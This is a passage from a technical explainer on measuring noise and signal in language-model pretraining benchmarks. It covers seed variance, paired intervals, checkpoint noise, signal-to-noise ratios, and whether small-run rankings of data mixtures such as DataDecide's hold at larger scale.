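Because Madaan and colleagues kept the data order fixed, their figures could understate the variation between ordinary runs, in which a new seed usually changes both. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) suggests that the understatement is small. Its experiments used 300-million-parameter models trained on 200 million tokens, with five runs for each kind of randomness:

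| What the seed changed | Standard deviation of the final loss |
|---|---|
| Starting weights only | 0.0076 |
| Data order only | 0.0072 |
| Both | 0.0082 |

When both sources are changed, the measured value is much closer to that of either source alone than to the roughly 0.0105 expected if they added up as independent errors. The proposed explanation is that training amplifies small disturbances, so any one of them is enough to change the course of a run and a second adds little. However, each row has only five runs, and the runs were compared on loss, which may not behave like benchmark scores.

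*Physics of Language Models* (2025) reports benchmark results for 1.3-billion-parameter models trained on 100 billion tokens with eight seeds. Accuracy varied greatly between seeds, and it still varied substantially when the data order was fixed and only the initial weights differed. HellaSwag scores were again relatively stable.

### Which error matters when comparing data mixtures

Madaan and colleagues consider the seed deviation more useful than the sampling interval for a developer choosing between two mixtures. All the candidate models are scored on the same test, so a test that happens to be easy raises all their scores. The developer needs to know whether training on the same mixture again could produce a gap as large as the one between the two mixtures.

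Suppose a developer trains one model on each mixture, and both mixtures have the same seed deviation σ. The difference between the two scores then has a standard deviation of √2 × σ, and seeds alone will produce a gap larger than 1.96 × √2 × σ about one time in twenty. From the table above, this threshold is roughly 0.6 points on HellaSwag and cloze MMLU, 1.6 on multiple-choice MMLU, 3.1 on HumanEval and 6.0 on COPA. Many ablations are decided by a difference of a point or two. A single pair of runs could show a difference that small on HellaSwag and cloze MMLU, but not on the other tests. The thresholds come from a 7-billion-parameter recipe and may differ for smaller models or other data.

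*ReScraper* trained with five seeds on each of two corpora and found a gap in scores that was large compared with the variation between seeds. The average composite scores differed by 0.0123, more than three times the standard deviation for either corpus (0.0039 and 0.0036). The single runs in the paper's main comparison still showed a somewhat larger gap of 0.0140.

Wang (2025) argues in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* that seed experiments leave out the noise from the choice of questions. Suppose model A gets 50 of 100 true-or-false questions right, model B gets 52, and both would give the same answers every time. A seed experiment would find no noise, yet B might well score lower than A on another 100 questions of the same kind. Training curves have the same weakness. Every checkpoint answers the same questions, so the gap between two curves could come from the choice of questions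 even if the curves never cross.

The usual interval is too pessimistic for such a comparison, though, because it ignores the fact that both models took the same test. Miller and Wang both recommend a paired comparison, which looks at the difference between the two models on each question. Its standard error follows from those of the two models and the correlation r between their scores on individual questions:

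SE(A − B) = √(SE_A² + SE_B² − 2 × r × SE_A × SE_B)

Suppose model A scores 51% and model B scores 49% on a test of 1,000 questions. Both are right on 450 questions and both are wrong on 450. A alone is right on 60, and B alone on 40. If the scores came from two separate sets of 1,000 questions, the 95% interval for the difference would be ±4.4 points. Comparing the models question by question gives a paired interval of just under ±2.0 points, because the 900 questions on which they agree provide no evidence about which is better. A's two-point lead is therefore borderline significant. Pairing often narrows the interval less than in this example. Across many pairs of finished models, Wang found that the paired interval for a difference is usually about as wide as the ordinary interval for one model's score. On HumanEval, this lowers the gap needed for significance between two models near 50%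 from 11 points to 8.

A paired interval shows whether one model would also beat another on new questions, while the seed deviation shows whether another run on the same mixture would score about the same. The seed deviation matters most for choosing a mixture, because the developer will train the large model from scratch and keep only the recipe. But someone who concludes that a mixture teaches more science, rather than just more of the answers to one science test, also needs the paired interval.

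### Checkpoints as a substitute for repeat runs

Most teams can't train ten copies of a model to measure the seed deviation, but they usually have several checkpoints from one run, and scores vary between those too. Heineman and colleagues found that a 1-billion-parameter model's accuracy on ARC-Challenge ranged over 1.7 points, or about 20 questions, within the last 30 checkpoints.

To find out whether this movement could stand in for the more expensive kinds of noise, they trained 20 models with 1 billion parameters, ten with different starting weights and ten with different data orders. They then measured four things on each benchmark:

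- **Initialisation noise:** the standard deviation between runs with different starting weights, after averaging each run's last 20 checkpoints.
- **Data-order noise:** the same calculation for runs with different data orders.
- **Whole-run noise:** the average size of the change from one checkpoint to the next over a full run, minus the average net improvement.
- **Late checkpoint noise:** the standard deviation of the last 20 checkpoints of a run.

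Benchmarks with high late checkpoint noise also had high noise of the other kinds. R², the share of the variation between benchmarks that a straight line accounts for, was 0.82 for initialisation noise, 0.86 for data-order noise and 0.95 for whole-run noise. Heineman and colleagues use late checkpoint noise as their general measure because it tends to be high when the other kinds are, and measuring it requires no extra training. Five checkpoints give a rough estimate. With 20, the estimate was reliably within 20% of the value from 30 checkpoints for most benchmarks, but not for MMLU.

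These correlations show that a developer can use checkpoint noise to sort benchmarks into noisy and quiet ones. But the different kinds of noise may differ in size, so the developer can't simply use checkpoint noise in place of σ in the threshold above. Part of the agreement may also arise because Heineman and colleagues divide the standard deviations by the benchmark's average score, which tends to make a benchmark with a very low average look noisy on both measures.

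Early in training, scores are still rising, and a plain standard deviation counts that rise as noise. Five checkpoints that improve by exactly half a point each time have a standard deviation of 0.79 points, even though none of that variation is accidental. The whole-run measure subtracts the improvement, but the late checkpoint measure doesn't, because this isn't necessary late in training.

Checkpoints from one run also can't show how much other runs differ from it. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (2025) compares the predictions of Pythia models trained with different seeds. Between steps 256 and 2,000, or roughly 0.5 to 4 billion tokens, the predictions became much less similar, even though every model's loss kept falling. The smallest models' predictions never became much more similar again. When runs with different seeds learn an ability at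 different times, as in the attention-head experiments, scores can look steady across neighbouring checkpoints in each run while differing widely between runs.

Of the 50 runs that van der Wal and colleagues studied, two had final accuracies more than two standard deviations from the average for their size. Both were 410-million-parameter models whose loss spiked during training. A loss spike is a useful warning that a run's scores may be unusual, but a developer with only one run has no other scores to compare them with.

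### A gain that depended on the checkpoint

Comparing models at a single checkpoint can mislead, as a recent study of synthetic pre-pretraining shows. In this technique, developers briefly train a model on artificial sequences, such as nested brackets, before ordinary pretraining. Earlier work had suggested that the brackets teach the model something about grammar. Yamaguchi, Inaba and colleagues (2026) tested this idea in *Synthetic Pre-Pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior*. They used BLiMP, in which a model has to give the grammatical sentence of a pair a higher probability than the ungrammatical one. They compared a model that had the bracket training with one that had not, in each of the 12 combinations of three model sizes and four data mixtures.

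At step 10,000, the end of training, the 500-million-parameter model trained on the SmolLM3 mixture appeared to gain 2.93 points on BLiMP from the brackets. Averaged over six checkpoints from step 5,000 to step 10,000, the effect was −0.28. Scores were higher with the brackets at only two of the six checkpoints, and the effect at the five before the last averaged about −0.9. The learning rate had come down by the last checkpoint, so part of the difference could be real. But the final checkpoint did not consistently favour the brackets. When the team switched from the final checkpoint to the average, the effect on BLiMP changed sign in six of the 12 combinations, sometimes from a gain to a loss and sometimes from a loss to a gain.

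For the same models, the effect was much steadier when averaged over ten other benchmarks, including HellaSwag, ARC-Easy and SciQ. Its sign never changed, and the two estimates differed by 0.54 points on average, compared with 1.50 on BLiMP. Most of the movement on BLiMP came from questions on meaning, such as the use of quantifiers, where the effect's standard deviation between checkpoints averaged 5.7 points, compared with 0.9 for questions on syntax.

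Averaging checkpoints does not protect against an unusual seed. Yamaguchi and colleagues also measured how well models could repeat a list of nouns from earlier in the text, and the checkpoint averages improved in all 12 combinations. They repeated one of these, a 3-billion-parameter model, with two more seeds. The loss on the noun lists fell by 0.073 with the first seed, rose by 0.014 with the second, and fell by 0.040 with the third. The gain on the ten-benchmark average was much more consistent, varying by about 0.2 points across the three seeds.

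*Instability of LLM Pre-Pretraining* (2026) reports a similar problem with the technique in smaller models and several languages. Each setup ran three times, with only random differences between runs. In some setups, the model needed fewer tokens than the baseline in one run and more in another.

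## How is a benchmark's signal measured against its noise?

A useful benchmark needs signal as well as low noise. If every checkpoint of every model scored exactly 25% on a four-option test, the test would have no noise, but a developer would learn nothing from it. Researchers therefore compare the noise with a signal, such as a model's improvement during training, its distance from chance or its lead over other models.

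The FineTasks project at Hugging Face set the pattern in 2024 with four measures. To estimate noise, the team trained four extra models per language that differed in their seeds. Penedo and colleagues revised the definitions for FineWeb2 in 2025, and Qian and colleagues, at the University of Oslo, adopted three of the four in 2026. The same names cover slightly different calculations:

| Measure | FineTasks | FineWeb2 | Qian and colleagues |
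|---|---|---|---|
| Monotonicity | Spearman correlation of score with training step, averaged over models; at least 0.5 | The same | The same correlation, no threshold |
| Signal-to-noise ratio | Mean score at the end ÷ seed deviation averaged over the run; above 20 | Mean score ÷ seed deviation at each checkpoint, then averaged; at least 20 | Not used |
| Non-randomness | Best score − chance; no published threshold | (Best final score − chance) ÷ seed deviation near the end; at least 3 | (Best final score − chance) ÷ deviation over each model's last five checkpoints; no threshold |
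| Ranking consistency | No published threshold | No threshold | No threshold |

FineTasks kept 96 of 185 tasks, and FineWeb2 kept 84 of 197. Both exempted generative tasks, in which the model writes its answer, from the signal-to-noise threshold. Penedo and colleagues could not find a reliable threshold for ranking consistency, so they observed it without setting one. *FIN-bench-v2* (2025) also reports ranking consistency for Finnish tasks.

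Qian and colleagues apply the measures to whole evaluation setups, each of which gives every checkpoint one average score. They rank the setups on each measure and average the three percentile ranks, so a setup's grade depends on which other setups it is compared with.

### Monotonicity

Monotonicity is the rank correlation between training progress and score. Suppose that five successive checkpoints score 27%, 29%, 28%, 31% and 33%. From lowest to highest, their scores rank 1, 3, 2, 4 and 5. The Spearman correlation is:

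ρ = 1 − 6 × Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

Here n is the number of checkpoints and d is the difference between a checkpoint's place in training and the rank of its score. Two checkpoints are one place off, so Σd² = 2 and ρ = 1 − 12/120 = 0.9.

Madaan and colleagues use Kendall's τ, which compares the scores of checkpoints in pairs. For a curve where the later checkpoint scores higher in nine of the ten pairs and lower in one, τ = (9 − 1)/10 = 0.8. The same curve gets a different value under each correlation measure, so a threshold set for one doesn't apply to the other.

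The FineTasks threshold of 0.5 is lenient. If a score rises in a straight line over many checkpoints, with independent noise around the line, the correlation reaches about 0.5 when the rise over the whole run is only twice the standard deviation of the noise. A correlation of 0.9 requires a rise of about seven times that standard deviation. Even so, at least two tasks in the final FineWeb2 selection fall slightly short of 0.5. The Chinese part of AGIEval, a collection of exam questions, has 0.46, and the Swahili version of the reading test Belebele has 0.44.

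Rank correlations also don't measure the size of the improvement. A score that rises from 25.0% to 25.4% without falling has a monotonicity of 1, and so does one that rises steadily from 25% to 60%. For the E2LM competition, Yagoubi and colleagues combined monotonicity with a measure of how smooth the curve is, but neither measure depends on how far the score rises.

### Non-randomness

Non-randomness does take the size of the improvement into account:

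non-randomness = (best final score − chance level) / noise

If the best model scores 31% on a four-option test, where chance is 25%, and the noise is 0.5 points, non-randomness is (31 − 25)/0.5 = 12. A best score of 26% with the same noise gives 2, which is below the FineWeb2 threshold.

The result depends on how noise is measured. Penedo and colleagues took two random samples of web text and trained two models on each, with different seeds, so their noise includes the effects of both the sample and the seed. Qian and colleagues had no repeat runs, so they used the variation over each model's last five checkpoints, which can include some genuine improvement. A threshold of 3 under one measure may not be equivalent to 3 under the other.

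The formula uses the best of several models, whose score is partly due to luck. If five models all guess, and their scores differ only by independent, normally distributed noise, the highest score will average about 1.2 standard deviations above chance. With 25 models, it will average about 2.0. A threshold of 3 is above both figures, but the margin shrinks as the number of models grows.

Taking a maximum at an earlier step, over prompts, causes a larger problem. Many tasks in the Oslo study come with several prompts, and a setup can use either the average score over the prompts or the highest. Qian and colleagues compared 672 pairs of setups that differed only in this choice. Using the highest score gave better non-randomness in 80% of pairs, mainly because it increased the distance from chance. But part of this gain is automatic, because the formula still subtracts the chance level for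 a single prompt and so counts the benefit of picking the luckiest prompt as signal. After 2 billion tokens, the highest accuracy was already a mean of 3.0 points above the average, compared with 5.3 points at the end of training.

### Dividing the score by its noise

Madaan and colleagues define the signal-to-noise ratio as the mean score of their ten 7-billion-parameter models at the last checkpoint, divided by the standard deviation of those scores. FineTasks and FineWeb2 use similar ratios. Such ratios have a serious weakness on multiple-choice tests, because the mean score includes the points a model would earn by guessing.

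The table uses the published figures. The last column shows the result of subtracting the chance level first, a correction absent from the published analysis.

| Benchmark | Mean score (%) | Chance (%) | Seed deviation (points) | Mean ÷ deviation | (Mean − chance) ÷ deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, multiple choice | 25.86 | 25 | 0.49 | 52 | 1.8 |
| ARC-Challenge | 39.71 | 25 | 0.87 | 46 | 17 |
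| COPA | 78.80 | 50 | 2.04 | 39 | 14 |
| AGIEval | 23.44 | 20 | 0.93 | 25 | 3.7 |
| GSM8K | 4.10 | 0 | 0.52 | 7.9 | 7.9 |
| HumanEval | 11.89 | 0 | 1.75 | 6.8 | 6.8 |

MMLU ranks first of these six by the published ratio, even though the models scored barely above chance on it, and falls to last after the correction. GSM8K and HumanEval keep their ratios because guessing scores zero on them, and both overtake AGIEval.

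The same weakness affects the FineTasks threshold. A model that guesses on a four-option test exceeds the required ratio of 20 whenever the noise is below 1.25 points, and on a two-option test whenever it is below 2.5 points. A generative task with a score of 10% passes only if the noise is below 0.5 points. Penedo and colleagues exempted generative tasks because they found them considerably noisier, but part of the difference probably comes from the formula.

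In FineWeb2, for example, the French MMLU has a signal-to-noise ratio of 108, while FQuAD, a French reading test with written answers, has a ratio of 15 and would fail without the exemption. Non-randomness, which subtracts chance, reverses their order, with 11 for MMLU and 19 for FQuAD. The two measures also use different models and checkpoints, but that is unlikely to explain such a large reversal.

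The chance level also complicates comparisons between metrics. Madaan and colleagues report a considerably higher signal-to-noise ratio with continuous metrics than with accuracy on every benchmark they compared. On HellaSwag, the ratio is 608 for accuracy and 1,921 for the continuous metric. But the continuous score there is 0.2833, and a model that divided its probability evenly among the four options would score 0.25. Subtracting chance from both scores reverses the order, with ratios of about 390 for accuracy and 230 for the continuous metric. On ARC-Challenge, the continuous metric still has the higher ratio after this correction, at 26 against 17. The corrected ratios assume that the continuous score is the correct answer's share of the probability on all the options, which the published values suggest.

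For generative tasks, the continuous metric is the negative log-probability of the correct answer, so lower is better. If the noise stays the same, a worse model has a higher signal-to-noise ratio, which means this kind of ratio doesn't measure signal.

### Dividing the gap between models by the noise

Subtracting chance still doesn't show whether a benchmark can distinguish between models. Madaan and colleagues' ten models share one recipe, so their mean score contains no information about how a different recipe would do. Heineman and colleagues made this objection and defined the signal as the spread of scores across a group of models trained with similar amounts of compute:

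signal = (highest score − lowest score) / mean score of the models

noise = standard deviation over a model's final checkpoints / mean score over those checkpoints

A benchmark's signal-to-noise ratio is its signal divided by its noise. In one comparison, models were about equally far apart on CommonsenseQA (a test of everyday knowledge) and MMLU, with signals of 0.056 and 0.054. The noise was 0.01 on CommonsenseQA and 0.004 on MMLU, which gives ratios of roughly 6 and 14. The differences between models were therefore easier to trust on MMLU.

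When the two mean scores are similar, they cancel out, and the ratio is the gap between the best and worst models divided by the noise. A chance level of 25% then no longer inflates the ratio.

But noise also creates a gap between the best and worst models, and this gap grows with the number of models. If all the models are equally good and their scores differ only by independent, normally distributed noise, the expected gap is:

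| Number of equally good models | Expected gap between highest and lowest (standard deviations) |
|---|---|
| 2 | 1.1 |
| 8 | 2.8 |
| 10 | 3.1 |
| 25 | 3.9 |
| 100 | 5.0 |

Heineman and colleagues calculated their main ratios from 25 models, each trained on a different corpus. Noise alone would give a ratio of about 3.9 on average, and more than 5.2 about one time in twenty. For models with 1 billion parameters trained on 100 billion tokens, they report ratios of 1.2 for GSM8K, 1.9 for Minerva MATH (a set of competition problems) and 4.2 for PIQA (a test of physical common sense). By this standard, none of these three ratios is good evidence that the models differ. The ratios for MMLU (9.8), HellaSwag (11.8) and ARC-Easy (21.0) are too large for noise of this size to explain.

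This comparison is an inference from the published ratios, and Heineman and colleagues did not test it. It assumes that scores vary as much between late checkpoints as between separate runs. If separate runs vary more, equally good models would differ by more than 3.9 checkpoint deviations, and the margin for HellaSwag would be smaller than it looks.

Some ratios are also far below 3.9, which is odd because real differences between models should only widen the gap. One possible reason is the division by the mean. Suppose that two models score 1% and 4% on GSM8K, each with noise of 0.3 points. Their relative noise is 0.30 and 0.075, or 0.19 on average, whereas dividing 0.3 by their joint mean of 2.5% would give only 0.12. So if the relative noise is averaged over models, as the definition implies, the weakest models can raise it greatly. Improvement over the last five checkpoints would also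 count as noise. A ratio of 1.2 is therefore a reason to distrust GSM8K accuracy at this stage, but it doesn't prove that the 25 models are equally good at arithmetic.

The ratio also depends on which models are compared. For ARC-Easy, it was 21.0 among models trained on the 25 corpora, but 7.9 among at least eight published models trained with about as much compute as OLMo 2 1B. The published models differed in much more than their data, and the expected gap is also smaller with fewer models. A developer also can't use the same ratio for a benchmark at every scale. HellaSwag's ratio fell from 39.8 at the 1B level to 8.2 among models trained with as much compute as OLMo 2 32B, because most of the larger models do well on it, while Minerva MATH's ratio rose from 2.3 to 10.2.

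Finally, the gap depends on only two models. If 24 models score 40% and one trained on very poor text scores 30%, the ratio is large, but the benchmark can't help anyone choose among the 24.

The standard deviation of the models' scores is a safer measure of spread because it uses every model and doesn't grow systematically with their number, though one outlier can still raise it. If the models are equally good, the ratio is about 1 whether there are eight or 100. At a ratio of 2, noise accounts for roughly a quarter of the variance between models. Heineman and colleagues compared about 20 measures of spread and chose the gap because it was the most closely related to correct decisions at larger scale. The standard deviation was almost as good (R² of 0.566 against 0.569).

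### A steady curve that separates nothing

A benchmark can pass the thresholds for monotonicity, signal-to-noise ratio and non-randomness and still be useless for choosing between models. The table shows invented scores for models trained on three corpora:

| Training tokens (billions) | Model A (%) | Model B (%) | Model C (%) | Order, best first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 30.0 | 30.4 | 30.2 | B, C, A |
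| 40 | 34.3 | 34.0 | 34.1 | A, C, B |
| 60 | 37.2 | 37.3 | 37.5 | C, B, A |
| 80 | 39.6 | 39.5 | 39.3 | A, B, C |
| 100 | 41.2 | 41.5 | 41.3 | B, C, A |

Every model improves at every checkpoint, so monotonicity is 1. Suppose chance is 25% and the noise is 0.3 points throughout. Non-randomness is then (41.5 − 25)/0.3 = 55, and the final mean score divided by the noise is 138. Both are far above the thresholds. But the order of the models changes at every checkpoint, and the final gap between the best and worst models is only 0.3 points, or one standard deviation of the noise. Noise alone would give three equally good models an average gap of 1.7 standard deviations.

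The Arabic version of Belebele in FineWeb2 also passed, with a monotonicity of 0.61, a signal-to-noise ratio of 58 and a non-randomness of 14.7, but its ranking consistency was only 0.13, where 1 would mean that the models' order never changed. The corpora may have been about equally good for reading comprehension, so the low consistency doesn't necessarily make Belebele a bad test. The same models were much easier to rank on the Arabic HellaSwag, which had a consistency of 0.97.

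Qian and colleagues acknowledge a related limit, which is that a setup can do well on all their measures while testing only a narrow ability or missing differences in the training data that matter later. They left out the signal-to-noise ratio because researchers estimate it in different ways, and the estimates aren't directly comparable.

### Choosing tasks in practice

The team behind the Hindi model LilMoo, which has 0.6 billion parameters, used measures of this kind to choose among ten benchmarks in 2026. As *Raising Bars, Not Parameters* describes, they tested a checkpoint about every 10 billion tokens. They then calculated the Spearman correlation, the average change from one checkpoint to the next, and a signal-to-noise ratio. They also recorded when each score first came out at least five points above chance:

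| Benchmark | Tokens needed to pass chance by five points | Kept |
|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag, CSQA, Global PIQA | 10 billion (the first checkpoint tested) | Yes |
| ARC | 168 billion | Yes |
| MMLU, MILU | Never | Yes |
| IndicXNLI, IITP-MR | 10 billion | No |
| COPA | 21 billion | No |
| TruthfulQA | Never | No |

An early score above chance isn't enough to show that a benchmark tracks training progress. On IITP-MR, a test of sentiment in film reviews, the score was above chance at the first checkpoint but correlated negatively with training progress. The case for keeping MMLU is weaker because the team described its curve as erratic, even though they listed it among the benchmarks that reliably follow improvement.

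The Hindi team's signal-to-noise ratio may have contributed to this. The team divided a benchmark's mean score by its standard deviation over the checkpoints of the training run, as the Portuguese team did in *Tucano 2 Cool*, so learning counts as noise. A benchmark that rises from 30% to 46% in four equal steps has a mean of 38%, a standard deviation of 6.3 points and a ratio of 6. One that stays between 24.8% and 25.2% can have a ratio above 150. The ratio therefore tends to be higher for benchmarks on which the model learns nothing, while the Spearman correlation tends to be higher for those on which it improves. The Hindi team also analysed only one model, so it could not check whether any of the ten benchmarks would separate two training recipes.

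For Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues used Heineman and colleagues' definition. They measured noise across the last 50 checkpoints of OLMo 2 13B and signal across ten other models trained with about the same amount of compute. They dropped BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, after finding that models usually swung between predicting the more common answer and the less common one. They also replaced samples of 1,000 questions with full test sets where available. CruxEval, in which a model predicts the inputs and outputs of short programs, was noisy too. They kept it because they considered the ability it tests important and distinct, but left its score out of the average they used during midtraining, a later stage of training on selected data.

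## Do early rankings of models hold later and at larger scale?

A developer who chooses a data mixture from small or early runs assumes that the candidates will stay in the same order. A high signal-to-noise ratio makes this assumption safer, because the gaps between the models are then probably real. But even a real advantage after 10 billion tokens may reverse after a trillion, or in a model ten times the size. Researchers check for this by comparing the rankings from small or early runs with those from larger or later ones.

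### Counting pairs

Suppose that a developer trains a small model and a large model on each of four corpora:

| Corpus | Small model (%) | Large model (%) |
|---|---|---|
| A | 41 | 55 |
| B | 39 | 58 |
| C | 36 | 52 |
| D | 34 | 47 |

Four corpora make six pairs. In five pairs the same corpus wins at both sizes, which makes these pairs concordant. Only A and B swap places, so that pair is discordant. Kendall's τ is the difference between the two counts, divided by the number of pairs:

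τ = (concordant − discordant) / all pairs = (5 − 1)/6 = 0.67

Decision accuracy, the measure that Magnusson and colleagues used for DataDecide, is the share of pairs in the same order, here 5/6 or 83%. If there are no ties, every pair is either concordant or discordant, and one measure follows from the other:

decision accuracy = (τ + 1)/2 = (0.67 + 1)/2 = 0.83

If two rankings are unrelated, they are as likely to disagree as to agree on the order of any pair of models, so τ averages 0 and decision accuracy averages 50%. A decision accuracy of 80% corresponds to a τ of only 0.6.

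With few models, a random ranking can score well by luck. Four models can be ranked in 24 ways, and four of those rankings get at least five of the six pairs right, so a random ranking has a decision accuracy of 83% or better one time in six. With 25 models, the decision accuracy of a random ranking has a standard deviation of about 7 points, so anything between 36% and 64% is compatible with guessing.

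Under Magnusson and colleagues' formula for decision accuracy, a tie between two small models counts as a wrong prediction unless the large models tie too. On a benchmark where small models fail nearly every question, many of them will have the same score, so decision accuracy can fall below 50% even though the ranking isn't misleading.

Ranking consistency applies Kendall's τ within a set of training runs. Qian and colleagues rank the models at every checkpoint, calculate τ between each ranking and the next, and average the results. They leave out the first half of training, when rankings change a lot. (The E2LM competition used a simpler version for two models.)

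A high average doesn't guarantee that the first ranking resembles the last, because small changes can add up. Four models can go from the order A, B, C, D to D, C, B, A in six steps that each swap two neighbours. Every step has a τ of 0.67, so ranking consistency is also 0.67, but τ between the first and last rankings is −1. Ranking consistency also depends on how often the developer saves checkpoints, since models have less time to change places when checkpoints are close together.

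### Later, with another seed, or in a larger model

An early ranking can fail in several ways, and each needs its own test:

| Test | What changes | What can still mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Same runs, later checkpoint | Training length | An accident of the seed that lasts for the whole run |
| New runs, another seed | Starting weights, data order or both | A crossover later in training or at a larger size |
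| Larger models | Model size, and usually training length and seed | Settings or test questions that favour one corpus at every size |

Results for BoolQ show why the first test is easier to pass than the last. In DataDecide, small models' scores predicted the BoolQ ranking of the one-billion-parameter models no better than chance. Only scores from unfinished checkpoints of the one-billion-parameter runs did better. But Magnusson and colleagues defined the correct ranking by the average final scores of these same runs, so each checkpoint's score was partly being used to predict the final score of its own run. If a run happened to favour answering "yes" and kept doing so, that would have counted as a successful prediction.

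Seeds put a ceiling on decision accuracy even if no corpus ever overtakes another. Suppose that two corpora differ by a true gap d, and that single runs vary around their true averages with a standard deviation of σ. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, a developer who trains one model on each corpus picks the better one with probability Φ(d/(√2 × σ)), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution:

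| True gap d, in units of σ | Chance of picking the better corpus |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 0.5 | 64% |
| 1 | 76% |
| 2 | 92% |
| 3 | 98% |

On most tasks, Magnusson and colleagues found standard deviations of up to 2 points across random seeds for some corpora at one billion parameters. With a deviation of 2 points, comparing one run per corpus would identify a corpus whose true score is one point higher only 64% of the time. They therefore trained all the one-billion-parameter models to the end with three seeds and averaged the scores. Averaging reduces the noise in the reference ranking but does not remove it, so even a perfect prediction method would not match the ranking 100% of the time.

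### DataDecide

DataDecide is the largest public test of whether small training runs can show which data will work best at larger scale. Its 25 corpora include C4, Dolma, RefinedWeb, DCLM-Baseline and variants of such collections. Some variants leave out code or Reddit, others use stricter quality filters, and three mix Dolma with DCLM-Baseline in different proportions. The 14 model sizes run from 4 million to one billion parameters. Every model trained on about 100 tokens per parameter, which ranges from 0.4 billion tokens for the smallest models to 100 billion for the largest. The 1,050 models took about 820,000 processor-hours.

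The 80% result for models with 150 million parameters is based on average accuracy across ten benchmarks and means that roughly 240 of the 300 pairs of corpora were ranked correctly. Each of these models needs about 2% of the compute of a one-billion-parameter model, so screening all 25 corpora takes about half the compute of a single large run. Decision accuracy rose roughly with the logarithm of compute, so each doubling of compute added about the same number of percentage points.

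Small models trained to the end predicted the final ranking about as well as larger models stopped early, when both used the same amount of compute. For example, training a 150-million-parameter model to the end takes as much compute as training a 300-million-parameter model on about 7 billion of its 30 billion tokens.

Benchmarks differed far more. Heineman and colleagues reanalysed the DataDecide models and published decision accuracies for individual tasks. The table shows how well models with 150 million parameters predicted the order at one billion, using each task's usual score, along with the signal-to-noise ratio of the one-billion-parameter models:

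| Benchmark | Decision accuracy (%) | Signal-to-noise ratio |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy | 93.0 | 21.0 |
| MMLU | 89.0 | 9.8 |
| ARC-Challenge | 83.3 | 6.6 |
| Jeopardy (quiz questions) | 82.0 | 20.2 |
| HellaSwag | 74.3 | 11.8 |
| PIQA | 73.3 | 4.2 |
| TriviaQA (trivia questions) | 68.3 | 27.9 |
| SQuAD (reading comprehension) | 59.7 | 23.8 |
| AGIEval | 58.7 | 2.5 |
| SocialIQA (social situations) | 55.0 | 5.5 |
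| Minerva MATH | 51.0 | 1.9 |
| GSM8K | 46.0 | 1.2 |

The results for the five benchmarks from SQuAD down are within the range that a random ranking of 25 corpora could produce. At the other extreme, Magnusson and colleagues could consistently predict the ranking on ARC-Easy with a hundred-thousandth of the compute of the large runs. On HellaSwag, SocialIQA and WinoGrande, small models gave no useful information until compute passed a certain level, after which decision accuracy began to climb.

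Decision accuracy can be low because the large models' ranking is noisy. On GSM8K and Minerva MATH, Magnusson and colleagues found decision accuracy near chance with every metric they tried on the small models. It rose above 80% when they ranked the large models, as well as the small ones, by the probability of the correct answer. The large models, at one billion parameters, probably solve so few of these problems that their accuracy ranking is mostly noise, which the small models can't predict. The higher figure is less useful than it looks, though, because a developer usually wants to know which corpus will produce a model that solves more problems.

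Ranking corpora at one small model size can't predict a crossover, where one corpus overtakes another as models grow. The high decision accuracy suggests that crossovers were fairly rare. Yet Magnusson and colleagues found that the curves of score against model size often crossed, and they could not easily tell real crossings from noise.

### Signal-to-noise ratio and correct decisions

Heineman and colleagues asked whether a developer could tell in advance which benchmarks would lead to correct decisions. They measured signal and noise for DataDecide models with 60 to 750 million parameters and compared both with decision accuracy at one billion parameters. The ratio of signal to noise had a correlation of 0.791 with decision accuracy, while neither measure was a good predictor alone.

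This is expected from the table of true gaps, since the chance of a correct choice depends only on d/σ and so stays the same if both the gap and the noise double. Magnusson and colleagues saw the same thing when they plotted the gap and the noise separately for 150-million-parameter models. Some benchmarks with high decision accuracy, such as MMLU, had little noise, while others, such as ARC-Easy, had a wide spread between corpora.

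In a further test, Heineman and colleagues used small models with 300 million parameters. They randomly picked one of the last five checkpoints of each small and large model, and repeated this 10,000 times. On benchmarks with a high ratio, decision accuracy was higher and depended less on which checkpoints were picked.

With a correlation of 0.791, a straight-line fit to the ratios explains 63% of the variation in decision accuracy. That figure is probably a little high, because Heineman and colleagues chose their measure of spread for its link with correct decisions, and their own comparison of measures gives only 57% for it. The correlation is also quite uncertain if the number of separate benchmarks is small. With ten independent cases, the 95% interval for a correlation of 0.79 runs from about 0.3 to 0.95.

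The correlation is a tendency across benchmarks, so it supports preferring a benchmark with a high ratio, other things being equal. It doesn't show that such a benchmark will rank any two particular corpora correctly, or that it measures the ability the developer cares about. DataDecide stops at one billion parameters, so its results also don't show whether the relationship holds for much larger models.

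TriviaQA and SQuAD have the highest ratios in the table but only modest decision accuracies, while MMLU has a much higher decision accuracy with a ratio of 9.8. Across the 15 individual benchmarks for which Heineman and colleagues list both figures, the two correlate at only about 0.4. However, the table's ratios come from the one-billion-parameter models, whereas the correlation of 0.791 uses ratios from the small models used to make the prediction. TriviaQA and SQuAD require written answers, which a model with 150 million parameters may rarely get right. So a developer should measure the ratio at the size of the planned experiments rather than rely on a figure published for larger models.

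### A ranking can be stable and wrong

More seeds and longer runs reduce the risk of a chance result, but they don't correct an error that affects every run in the same way. If a test's questions happen to be about subjects that one corpus covers well, that corpus will lead at every checkpoint and with every seed. A training setting that suits one corpus better than another can have the same effect.

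Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) show in *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* that a small change in learning rate can reverse the ranking of two training datasets. They trained GPT2-Small (125 million parameters) on DCLM-Baseline and on a version of it with a stricter filter against repetitive text. At the lower learning rate, the original corpus gave the better loss and the better average on five benchmarks, but at the slightly higher rate the stricter version was better on both. These results are averages over three seeds, so a developer who had tried only one rate would have had little reason to doubt the ranking.

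Wang and colleagues explain the reversal with an approximation for a single training step. If η is the learning rate, the step changes the loss on the validation text (text held back for testing) by about

−η × a + ½ × η² × b

Here a measures how far a step that improves the model on the training text also improves it on the validation text. The second term, with b, comes from the curvature of the loss and typically represents overshooting. Suppose corpus A has a = 1.0 and b = 8, while corpus B has a = 0.9 and b = 4. At a learning rate of 0.01, the loss falls by 0.0096 with A and 0.0088 with B, so A looks better. At 0.1, it falls by 0.06 with A and 0.07 with B, so the ranking reverses. At very low learning rates, the second term almost vanishes and the ranking depends only on a.

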